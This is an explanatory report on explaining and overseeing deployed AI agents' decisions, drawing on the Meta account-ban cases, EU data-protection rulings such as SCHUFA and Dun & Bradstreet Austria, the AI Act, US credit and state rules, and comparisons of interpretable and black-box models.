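# Making the Decisions of Deployed AI Agents Understandable: Explanation, User Approval and Limits on Opaque Models

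## Why deployed agents are hard to understand, and what can be done

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with effects in the world, such as sending a message, refusing credit or running a command. Many agents act on predictions about people, for example that a borrower will default, that an account belongs to a fraudster or that a job applicant will do badly. The people affected often see the outcome but not the prediction or the reasons for it. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI), a branch of computer science, address this problem by developing ways to give reasons for a system's output. Some designers make agents wait for a person's approval, and others restrict what an opaque model may decide.

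In March 2026 Meta, the company behind Facebook and Instagram, notified Camille Hanson that it had flagged her accounts for deletion, citing its rules on fraud and deception. Hanson and her husband taught English through the accounts, which had nearly a million followers. She appealed, and a week later Meta turned her down, adding that it would permanently delete all her information and that she could not ask for another review. The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026), which draws on reporting by The New York Times, attributes the ban to AI and the refusal to an automated appeal. According to Notebookcheck, a technology news site, Meta never told her which post was the problem.

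Meta disputes that its automation does worse than people. Its spokesman Daniel Roberts said that the company's new AI moderation has an error rate 13% lower than that of its human reviewers and finds 10% more violations, and that older tools had banned all five of the accounts the Times had raised. Even if those figures are right, they are averages, and someone in Hanson's position wants to know whether her own case was a mistake. She cannot work that out without knowing what counted against her. She may not even know whether a person or software made the decision, since Meta says that humans handle such decisions, as Notebookcheck points out.

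An admission of error can leave the reason just as unclear. In the autumn of 2026, the campaign of Brazil's president Lula, the No Kings protest coalition and a Florida Senate candidate all faced restrictions on Meta's platforms. Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* that Meta blamed errors in its systems each time. Blaming system errors concedes the mistake but does not tell the account holder what triggered it.

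Such complaints are common. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, McConnell, a member of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, writes that Meta disables billions of accounts every year. Many of those closures have entirely legitimate reasons, he writes, but many others are both inexplicable and unexplained. An unexplained decision may have a good reason that the company has not disclosed, while an inexplicable one may have no reason that anybody could put into words.

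### Predictions, decisions, actions and the people around them

The part of an agent that makes predictions is usually a model, a mathematical function whose settings come from training on examples. A model is a black box when people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Ordinary software around the model turns its outputs into actions.

Suppose a moderation model reads an account's posts and returns a 93% probability of fraud. That number is a prediction, an estimate of something the operator does not know. The operator has set a rule to close every account that scores above 90%. Applying that rule to the prediction produces a decision, a choice among the things the agent could do. Closing the account is the action. Each step can go wrong. The estimate may be wrong about this account, the 90% threshold may be too low for a penalty as severe as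 permanent deletion, or the software may close the wrong account. An explanation that covers only the prediction therefore leaves out the threshold, which people chose and could have set differently.

Four roles recur below. The operator is the organisation that deploys the agent, here Meta. The user gives the agent its tasks or works with its output. The approver is the person who must say yes before the agent acts. The affected person is anyone the decision affects, whether or not they use the agent. Someone who tells an agent to buy them a train ticket and then confirms the payment is the user, the approver and an affected person.

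In institutions, the person who approves an agent's work and the person affected by it are different people. Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will "build a case"* (2026), a research note by Kerry Thornhill, describes a pilot at the US tax authority. Machine-learning models there already flag unusual tax returns, and a further stage compares the flagged returns with other data for signs of identity theft or fraud. The new agent then builds the case, and an employee decides on it. The employee and the taxpayer may never meet. A software vendor can also be involved. Workday, which sells personnel software, must face claims in a California lawsuit that its AI weeded out job applicants at other companies, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). No court has found these allegations true, but they illustrate how an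 applicant can deal with one company while a second company's model sorts the applications.

The people affected by a decision may also want opposite things. Adenuga and Dodge (2023), in *Conceptualizing the Relationship between AI Explanations and User Agency*, imagine a ride-hailing service that lets drivers veto passengers. The veto gives drivers more control, and passengers and the company less. Drivers might veto a passenger for living in a thinly populated district, or because the passenger's name suggests a certain background. The service has to decide whether to report each veto and what reason to give. The answer that suits the passenger may not suit the driver, so the instruction to "explain the decision" is incomplete until someone decides whom the explanation is for.

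### Three sources of opacity

In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity in systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters, credit scoring and card fraud detection. The first is deliberate secrecy, where a company or state knows how its system works but does not disclose it. The second is technical illiteracy, where most of the people a system affects cannot read its code even if it is public. The third arises from machine learning itself and the scale at which it operates. Training adjusts a very large number of settings until the outputs fit the examples, and the resulting calculation need not resemble human reasoning, so even the engineers who built the model may be unable to follow it.

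How much an explanation helps depends on which of these makes the agent hard to understand. It helps most when people lack expertise, because its purpose is to put a technical process into words a layperson can use. When the cause is secrecy, an explanation helps only if the operator is willing to give it or the law compels it. If Meta's system flagged one of Hanson's posts, for example, Meta could tell her which one without any new research.

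People affected by an opaque system can sometimes learn its effects without the operator's help. Shipt, an American grocery-delivery service, used to explain how it calculated its workers' wages, but then switched to an opaque algorithm. Workers anonymously contributed screenshots of their payment histories to an outside tool, which pooled them and showed the workers how the new algorithm had changed their pay, though not the formula it used. Adenuga and Dodge cite this as an example of collective control.

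Complexity is a harder obstacle to explanation, and there are two broad responses to it. One is to avoid the black box and use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. An example is a lender's scorecard that adds 30 points for steady employment, subtracts 40 for a past default and rejects any total below 50. The other is to keep the black box and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards. For instance, a second program might change an applicant's income and debts one at a time, measure how the black box's answers change, and report that debt mattered most. Adenuga and Dodge distinguish methods like this, which use only the model's inputs and outputs, from post-hoc methods that examine its internal structures.

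Post-hoc explanations leave the black box opaque. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2022) observes that post-hoc methods can explain a decision without following the reasoning that led to it. This is convenient because one method can serve many different systems, but it also means that the explanation can be wrong. An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that actually produced the decision, and plausible if it sounds right to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. For example, a refusal letter that cites a short credit history is faithful if the short history lowered the applicant's score. A letter that cites a missed payment will convince most people, even if the model ignored the payment and used the applicant's postcode. The applicant cannot tell which letter is faithful, and a plausible but unfaithful one may do more harm than no explanation,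 because the applicant will spend time fixing the wrong problem.

Decisions are also harder to explain when several organisations share them. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Piernot and Jankov, 2026) argues that European law is getting better at settling which organisation has the duty to explain, but that this organisation often lacks the evidence it needs to do so. For example, a lender that declines an application because of an AI-assisted credit score may be unable to reconstruct how the score was produced, even if it is willing to explain the decision and has expert staff.

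### Three measures and their purposes

The most direct measure is to tell people what the system predicted about them, what followed from the prediction and why. This helps them understand the decision and, once they understand it, object to it. *Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) describes an idealised challenge to an AI decision. The affected person learns of the decision, may ask for an explanation, considers whether a challenge is warranted, and argues for a change. The system may then respond with a justification, and finally somebody settles the dispute. An explanation gives the causes of an output, while a justification gives reasons for thinking the output is right. For example, "Your account scored above 90%" explains a ban but gives no reason to think the ban is right.

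Hanson could appeal, but without an explanation she had nothing specific to contest. She could deny being a fraudster, but she could not defend a post that nobody had identified. The Oversight Board's recommendations, as McConnell sets them out, would address this problem. Platforms should promptly tell users which rule they broke, what the penalty is, how to appeal, and whether and how they used AI in the review. Users should be able to submit written reasons with an appeal and keep access to the record after losing the account.

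An explanation can also fail because the person who receives it can do nothing with it. Adenuga and Dodge treat explanation as one of several possible first steps towards control. Knowing why something happened helps a person plan the next attempt, provided that there is something to attempt. They ask why a system should explain anything to people who have no satisfying action open to them. One reply is in their own example of the passenger, who may be powerless against a single veto but needs to know about a pattern of vetoes to complain of discrimination or change to another service. Still, the question is a fair test of any notice an operator sends. The Canadian Press' *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026) describes the case of Jasmine Ault of Toronto, who lost a 20-year-old Facebook account in September 2026 and could reach only Meta's chatbots, which were unable to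 resolve the matter. A better explanation from the chatbot would not have put her in touch with anyone who could restore the account.

Another measure is to require active approval. The agent stops before acting, explains what it intends to do and why, and proceeds only if a person says yes. The effect depends on who approves. If the approver is the affected person, approval can amount to consent. For example, if a traveller reads that an agent picked a non-refundable fare because it was the cheapest, and confirms the choice, the traveller has accepted the risk of not getting a refund. If the approver works for the operator, approval is a way of catching errors. The tax official in the American pilot cannot consent on the taxpayer's behalf. Consent would make no sense for Hanson's ban either, but a moderator who saw the flagged post could have asked whether it looked like fraud and refused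 to approve the ban.

That safeguard depends on the moderator's attention. Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, as when a moderator confirms the ban on an English teacher because the screen reads "fraud, 93%" and the queue is long. The approval step may then become a formality. Adenuga and Dodge use the term "illusory agency" for a control that appears to respond to the user but has no effect on the underlying process, and they mention crosswalk buttons and elevator door-close buttons. They would permit it only in low-stakes settings and only as a supplement to real control. An approval step at which no one ever refuses comes close to illusory agency, even if the software would obey a refusal.

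The remaining measure is to limit what the black box decides. An operator can replace it with an interpretable model, or keep it for a narrow task, such as flagging posts, and leave the penalty to a published rule or a person. Either way, less of the decision is opaque, and the rest can be explained faithfully. Errors also become easier to catch. Anyone with a lender's scorecard and an applicant's file can redo the sum and find the wrong entry, which gives the applicant a specific error to challenge.

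Taking a decision away from the model does not by itself make the decision clear. People wrote Meta's penalty rules, for example, yet the rules are still hard to understand. A user can lose an account by accumulating regular or severe "strikes", or at once for an "egregious" violation, and the Oversight Board found the difference between severe and egregious unclear and often contradictory. Similarly, a scorecard that a lender keeps secret is as opaque to the applicant as any neural network, so limits on opaque models must still be combined with informing the people affected.

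### From explaining classifiers to explaining agents

The demand for explanations predates the opaque models that now prompt it. Sado and colleagues trace it to the era of MYCIN, a 1970s expert system that advised doctors on treating infections. Its knowledge consisted of if-then rules that human specialists could read, so when a doctor asked the reason for a recommendation, the program could display the rules behind it.

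Neural networks have no such list to display. Much of the research on explaining them is what Sado and colleagues call data-driven explainability, which explains a model's output in terms of its input. This suits a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories such as "fraud" and "not fraud", because there is one case and one answer, and a useful explanation can point to the features of the case that affected the answer.

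Agents take more explaining because they pursue goals over time, choose among plans and change course when something unexpected happens. Sado and colleagues use the example of a robot that returns from exploring and reports to its human supervisor. The supervisor will want to know which alternatives the robot considered, what it did and why, where events departed from the plan, and how it adapted. A list of influential input features provides none of this information. Sado and colleagues call research on such questions goal-driven explainability. It aims to help lay users understand an agent well enough to anticipate what it can and cannot do.

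How far an agent can supply such an account depends on how it is built. Deliberative agents plan ahead using an internal model of the world. The most common design of this kind stores the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions explicitly, so an explanation can quote them. Reactive agents respond to each situation as it comes, without a world model, so an explanation of their behaviour has no stored plan to draw on. Many systems combine the two approaches. ARTUE, one of the planning agents in the review, compares what it observes with what its plan led it to expect. When the two differ, it generates an explanation for the discrepancy and uses it to set itself a new goal, so its later actions depend on that explanation.

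Agents that run on large language models have changed the problem again, because they can easily write fluent reasons for almost any action, before or after an answer. MYCIN also gave its reasons in plain words, but it did so by displaying the rules that had produced its advice. A language model's stated reasons are more output from the same black box, and experiments have shown that they can leave out what actually determined the answer.

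## Work out who is owed an explanation

To decide whom an explanation is for, the operator first lists the agent's decisions. Beside each one, the operator writes down the people it affects and what each of them needs before, during and after the decision.

Before the agent starts, people mostly need to know that software will assess them, what data it will use and whether they can choose another route. While the agent is working, they need a chance to supply or correct facts, and an approver needs enough information to disagree with the agent. After the decision, the affected person needs the outcome, the reasons and a way to reach someone who can change it.

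The list should cover everything the agent does that changes someone's position, including steps the operator may not think of as decisions. An agent that keeps asking a loan applicant for one more payslip until she gives up has in effect refused the loan, even though the file contains no refusal.

### A credit agent, decision by decision

Suppose a lender deploys an agent to handle online applications for personal loans. The agent reads the application, checks the applicant's identity, buys a score from a credit reference agency and grants the loan, refuses it or passes the file to a loan officer. It also sets the interest rate and can later cut a borrower's credit limit. The lender's list of who is owed an explanation might look like this.

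| Decision | People affected | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more documents | Applicant | Which documents the lender accepts | What is missing, and the deadline | Confirmation that the file is complete |
| Stop the application as suspected fraud | Applicant; anyone whose identity a thief has used | Notice that the lender checks identity | Another way to prove identity | Which check failed, as far as security allows, and a person to contact |
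| Refuse the loan | Applicant, co-applicant, guarantor | Notice of automated scoring and the sources of data | A chance to correct the data | The main reasons, the data used and a route to a person who can reverse the refusal |
| Set the interest rate | Applicant, guarantor | What affects the price | The offer, with time to compare it | Why the rate is higher than the advertised one |
| Pass the file to a loan officer | Applicant, loan officer | Notice that a person may decide | For the officer: the score, its main causes, its known limits and the original documents | For the applicant: who decided, and how much the score counted |
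| Cut an existing credit limit | Borrower, others who rely on the account | The terms that allow a cut | A warning before payments start to fail | The reason, and how to restore the limit |

Filling in the table also shows where a full explanation could do harm. If two partners apply together and the agent refuses them because one defaulted years ago, a full explanation to the other discloses the default. If the agent stops an application as fraud, the explanation may go to the fraudster. If a refusal is based on a credit agency's score, the lender should check that it can obtain the reasons behind the score while it can still add that right to its contract with the agency.

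The table records what people need, and the law entitles them to only part of it.

### European data protection law and the SCHUFA ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives rights to the data subject, the person the personal data is about. It places the matching duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Four GDPR articles matter most here.

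Articles 13 and 14 cover the "before" column. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person, and Article 14 when it obtains the data elsewhere, for example from a credit agency. Both require the controller to disclose any automated decision-making of the kind Article 22 regulates, with "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Article 15 entitles the person to the same information on request, along with a copy of the data.

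Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A controller that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

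In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a leading German credit agency, that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it. An applicant can then demand an explanation from the agency as well as the lender. The agency can't refuse on the grounds that it only calculated a number and the lender made the decision.

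The SCHUFA ruling did not settle what such an explanation must contain. The court had paused an Austrian case while it decided SCHUFA, and the Austrian judges did not withdraw their questions afterwards because the ruling had not answered them.

### The €10 phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone operator refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman whom the judgment calls CK. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had assessed her automatically and found that she was not creditworthy enough.

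CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The company challenged the order, arguing that it did not have to tell her more because of a trade secret. It had already told her, among other things, that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the company had broken the GDPR. The company still told CK nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, refused to enforce it, saying she had received enough information. CK then took the city to court.

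CK had good reason to doubt what Dun & Bradstreet had told her. The company had sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, yet the actual assessment was that she could not pay €10 a month. The Vienna court appointed an expert to say what information she would need, and the expert's list included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she received on each factor and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

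The Court of Justice reasoned that people have a right to information about an automated decision mainly so that they can express their view of the decision and contest it, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The court concluded that Article 15 contains a genuine right to an explanation of both how the mechanism works and its result. However complex the system is, the controller must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" concisely and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of their data the system used.

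The court ruled that neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed account of every step meets this test, because neither is concise and intelligible. Even a complete and accurate formula can leave CK unable to say what was wrong with her assessment. The court suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how much the result would have changed with different personal data, which is a form of counterfactual explanation. For instance, CK might learn that she would have passed with two more years at her current address.

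The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful as well as clear. But a short explanation is harder to check than the expert's list, which CK could have used to try to recalculate her score. The ruling partly makes up for this by letting her obtain the data held about her, to see whether they are correct, and the credit profile that the phone operator received. If that profile differs from the score she was sent, Dun & Bradstreet must explain the difference.

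The court also held that the GDPR does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally excluded access wherever it would compromise a business or trade secret. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must instead give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the applicant may see.

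The ruling did not end CK's dispute. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), points out that the court interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the case. More than five years after the Austrian decision in her favour, CK had won a clear statement of what she was entitled to know about a €10 contract, but the Vienna court still had to enforce it.

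### The AI Act and its postponed duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists these by use, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those that detect financial fraud. Under Article 13, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must make it transparent enough for the deployer, here the lender, to interpret its output. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to competent people with the necessary authority. The deployer must also tell people when a listed system makes or helps make decisions about them.

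Article 86 lets an affected person ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies to most Annex III systems, when the deployer has used the output to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be fully automated, so Article 86 can also cover a loan officer's refusal based on a score.

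These duties start on different dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the act's Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Articles 13, 14 and 26 are in those sections, so a lender does not yet have to comply with them. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the regulation did not postpone. According to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, obligations that the amendments do not specifically address keep their original dates. On that basis, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the general starting date.

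A loan applicant who relied on it in December 2026 would probably still fail. Most of Article 6, which determines when a system counts as high-risk, is also postponed, so the lender could argue that no system yet has that status. The amended Article 111(2) is a more serious obstacle. If a high-risk system is already on the market or in service when Chapter III starts to apply, the act binds its operators, including deployers, only if its design changes significantly from then on. Any credit model in use today would fall under this exemption.

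Read literally, then, Article 86 is in force but gives the applicant almost nothing to enforce before December 2027. Even after that date, a private lender that keeps an older model unchanged could escape it, while providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. The applicant can argue that the recital on this exemption concerns providers that go on selling an existing design without new certification, which has little to do with a person's right to an explanation from a lender. But the wording of Article 111(2) is broader than the recital and favours the lender.

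The GDPR is therefore the firmer basis for a claim. The July 2026 regulation amended the AI Act and two product safety laws but did not change the GDPR. In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR in a separate bill. The bill would let a company treat a fully automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision.

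### Reasons for refused credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whether or not a computer was involved. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must state the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The reasons must be factors the lender really used, but the lender need not explain how or why each one counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" can therefore be an adequate reason in the United States, whereas under the Court of Justice's suggestion CK would learn what difference a longer residence would have made.

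If a refusal relies on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to name the agency that supplied it. The applicant can then obtain a free copy and dispute any errors.

California and Colorado have added rules on automated decisions in lending, employment, housing, education and healthcare. Both states' rules take effect on 1 January 2027. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) finds that they differ most in how much automation triggers them.

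California's rules apply only if the system makes a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it alongside other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. When the rules apply, the business must explain beforehand how the system works, which categories of data affect its output and what happens to people who opt out. Afterwards, a consumer can find out how the system processed their information, what it produced and how the business used the result. The business must also offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision, with some exceptions, such as for certain hiring tools.

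Colorado's law covers more decisions but requires less for each one. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies if a system's output is more than a minor factor in a decision and affects the outcome, even if a loan officer is involved. The law has no minimum company size, and according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026), it covers several kinds of data that California's rules exempt.

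A lender in Colorado must tell applicants in advance that it uses such a system, which it can do with a prominent public notice. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, it must describe in plain language the decision and the system's part in it. It must also explain how to request the system's name and the types and sources of the data used. The applicant may ask the lender to correct wrong data and to have a person review the decision. A federal credit notice can satisfy these disclosure duties if it contains everything the state requires.

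The Colorado statute does not itself require the lender to give the reasons for the outcome. The state's attorney general must set the details by regulation, and an August 2026 draft would have required the principal reasons "with specificity", according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026). The law firm warned employers that they could not use a vendor's tool in Colorado unless the vendor could supply the reasons for an individual output. The attorney general's office issued a revised draft on 6 October and must adopt final rules by 1 January.

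Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) says in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that companies need more time, at least twelve months after the final rules appear. The attorney general's office has offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), though in late November Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the starting date.

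### People and decisions that the rules miss

The word "solely" in Article 22 creates an obvious loophole. If the credit agent passes a file to a loan officer who confirms the refusal, the lender can say that a person decided. SCHUFA limits this argument where the officer draws strongly on the score, but the applicant may be unable to prove how strongly. California's test at least covers what the reviewer knows and does, but an officer could pass it and still follow the score in nearly every case. Many agents work alongside people, so Colorado's test of whether the output affected the decision suits them better.

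Some decisions fall outside the rules because of their subject. Colorado excludes fraud prevention and content moderation, so its law would not help an applicant whom the credit agent rejects for suspected fraud, or a teacher whose account Meta deletes. One reason for the fraud exclusion is that a detailed explanation could teach criminals how to avoid detection. But someone wrongly marked as a fraudster may need an explanation more than someone who narrowly missed a credit score cutoff.

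A decision about one person can also affect others. Refusing a loan may harm a guarantor, a partner who would have lived in the house or an employee of the small firm that applied. The GDPR's right to an explanation belongs to the person whose data the system used to reach a decision about them, so it gives these people little. The operator can still tell them which general criteria it applies and how the applicant can challenge the result, without disclosing the applicant's data. This is one reason to list the people affected before checking who has a legal claim.

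Even someone with a clear right to an explanation may be unable to change the decision. If CK wins completely, she gets an explanation and a chance to contest the assessment, but no phone contract. Article 86 grants a right to an explanation but no separate right of appeal, and Regulation B does not oblige an American lender to reconsider. Colorado requires human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable" and does not require a business to correct a prediction or a score. Applicants cannot sue under the new law, because only the attorney general can enforce it. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for enforcement in the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of an additional full-time employee.

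The Court of Justice of the European Union reasons that nobody can contest a decision effectively without knowing the reasons for it, and this seems right. CK could not have pointed to the conflict between her good score and her refusal if she had never seen the score. Applicants can also use the reasons outside an appeal, to correct an agency's records, apply to a lender with different criteria or bring a discrimination claim, which Colorado's law does not rule out. But in Europe a company may refuse a request for personal data made solely to claim compensation, according to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of 'abusive' request for access*.

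The court's argument shows that an applicant needs reasons to contest a decision, but the applicant also needs someone who can reverse it. For the credit agent, the "after" column should therefore name a reviewer as well as list the reasons. The lender can use Colorado's definition of meaningful human review, which requires the reviewer to have the authority to override the decision and the training to review it, to consider the available primary evidence, and not to default to the system's output. The reviewer also needs to know the principal factors behind that output, so the lender owes an explanation to its own staff as well as to the applicant.

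## Limit what the opaque model decides

An operator can make a decision easier to review by reducing the black box's role in it. The four main ways are to replace the black box with an interpretable model, let the black box read documents or propose options while explicit rules decide, copy its behaviour into a decision tree, or limit the actions it can take. The choice depends mainly on the data and on how open-ended the agent's job is.

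### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued that high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or medical care, should come from interpretable models rather than black boxes with explanations attached. She reasons that a post-hoc explanation cannot match the black box in every case, because if it did, it could replace the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and readers cannot tell whether their own case is among them.

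An explanation that closely reproduces a model's outputs may still use different factors from the model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model can imitate COMPAS by using race even if COMPAS never does.

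This argument works best against explanations that summarise a whole model. A statement about a single decision, such as "you would have qualified with $1,000 less debt", can be exactly true, because the lender can check it by running the model again with the lower debt. Rudin objects to such statements for other reasons: the smallest change that would reverse a decision may differ from person to person, and knowing it does not help an official weigh facts that are missing from the data. The COMPAS score, for instance, does not include the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know the score leaves it out.

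Complicated models also give people more chances to make data entry mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If people enter 1% of them wrongly, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

### Three rules that matched COMPAS

Rudin sets COMPAS beside a complete model that fits in four lines:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
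- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

This is a rule list, in which the first rule that fits decides the case. An algorithm called CORELS produced it from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

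share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.005, a further rule must remove at least half a percentage point of errors to earn its place. The search is hard because the number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS can rule out most of them mathematically and prove that no better list remains.

According to *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), CORELS's rule lists were right about 66.5% of people in held-out data, and COMPAS was right about 66.0%, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of arrest. The difference is well within the variation between test sets.

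However, COMPAS was not a very strong baseline. Experts designed it without machine learning, and Rudin notes that, judging by its documentation, people could probably understand it if the company published it. The result is therefore better evidence against buying a secret score than against using a complex model. Both methods were also wrong about a third of the time, which suggests that the available data do not predict arrests well.

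Rudin argues that simple models can often do well because, when data are limited, many different models may fit them almost equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied the set is, the more likely it is to contain a model simple enough to read. This is a reason to look for such a model, but not a guarantee that one exists for a particular problem.

The rule list is readable but not obviously fair. Among people who were not arrested again, both CORELS and COMPAS wrongly predicted an arrest at a much higher rate for Black people than for white people, even though the rule list does not mention race. The list also predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no criminal record. A defence lawyer can read and challenge that rule, which is an advantage over a secret score, but a court could still adopt it.

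### What interpretability costs in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, particularly when the data has meaningful features, such as income or number of missed payments. In a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO, entrants had to build a black-box model that predicted defaults and then explain it. Interpretable models predicted defaults just as well, and one of them won a prize.

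Both kinds of model have improved since then. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a leading interpretable method for tabular data (data in rows and columns). It learns a curve for each feature and a table for some pairs of features, then sums their values to make a prediction. The usual black-box alternatives are boosted trees such as XGBoost, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. The newest alternatives are tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained on a large collection of tables that can then make predictions for a new table without retraining.

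Researchers often compare such models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case, such as a defaulter, a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, found that EBM averaged 0.9080 and XGBoost 0.9079 on 24 real datasets. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports 0.843 for EBM and 0.844 for both the best boosted trees and a foundation model on a heart-disease screening task. The EBM scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while the foundation model took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

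Broader comparisons are less favourable. The public benchmark TabArena (*TabArena*, 2025) rates models with the Elo system used in chess. A lead of 400 points means that a model should win on about 91% of datasets (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). For each model, the benchmark also records how much lower, on average, the best method's error on each dataset is than the model's. *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces the October 2026 leaderboard, which covers 99 entries and 51 datasets. The table shows five of the entries.

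| Model | Kind | Elo | How much lower the best method's error is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model | 1,957 | 4% |
| XGBoost, tuned | Boosted trees | 1,359 | 18% |
| EBM, tuned | Interpretable | 1,254 | 21% |
| Random forest, default settings | Many trees averaged | 1,000 | 28% |
| Linear model, tuned | Interpretable | 988 | 34% |

By these ratings, XGBoost should beat EBM on about 65% of datasets, usually by a small margin, while Kumo-Tabular should beat EBM on about 98%. The top model on the first leaderboard, in June 2025, was only 123 points ahead of XGBoost, but Kumo-Tabular is now 598 points ahead. Rudin's claim holds up fairly well against the black boxes of 2018, but less well against the best ones of 2026.

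The gap is smaller in lending. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. The foundation model TabPFN-3 came first with an average AUC of 0.764, against 0.750 for the best boosted trees. The study did not test EBM, but it did include logistic regression, the usual basis for a credit scorecard. In an experiment on six of the datasets, with the default rate set at 15%, logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.716 and TabPFN-3 reached 0.783. Out of every 1,000 pairs of a defaulter and a non-defaulter, TabPFN-3 would therefore rank about 67 more correctly.

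Logistic regression predicted the overall default rate more accurately than TabPFN-3. Its average error was 0.08 percentage points, while TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults in all 14 datasets, by 1.42 points on average. This bias matters to a lender that refuses everyone above a fixed risk, although the lender can correct it by recalibrating the model.

An average is a poor guide to results on a particular lender's data. In *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression nearly matched XGBoost on one dataset, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that is at most 1) of 0.701 against 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored 0.358, while XGBoost scored 0.974 and a single decision tree 0.932. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared seven interpretable methods on 79 classification datasets and found no consistent winner, so an operator has to try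 several on its own data. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models, moving gradually to more complex ones and measuring the gain at each step.

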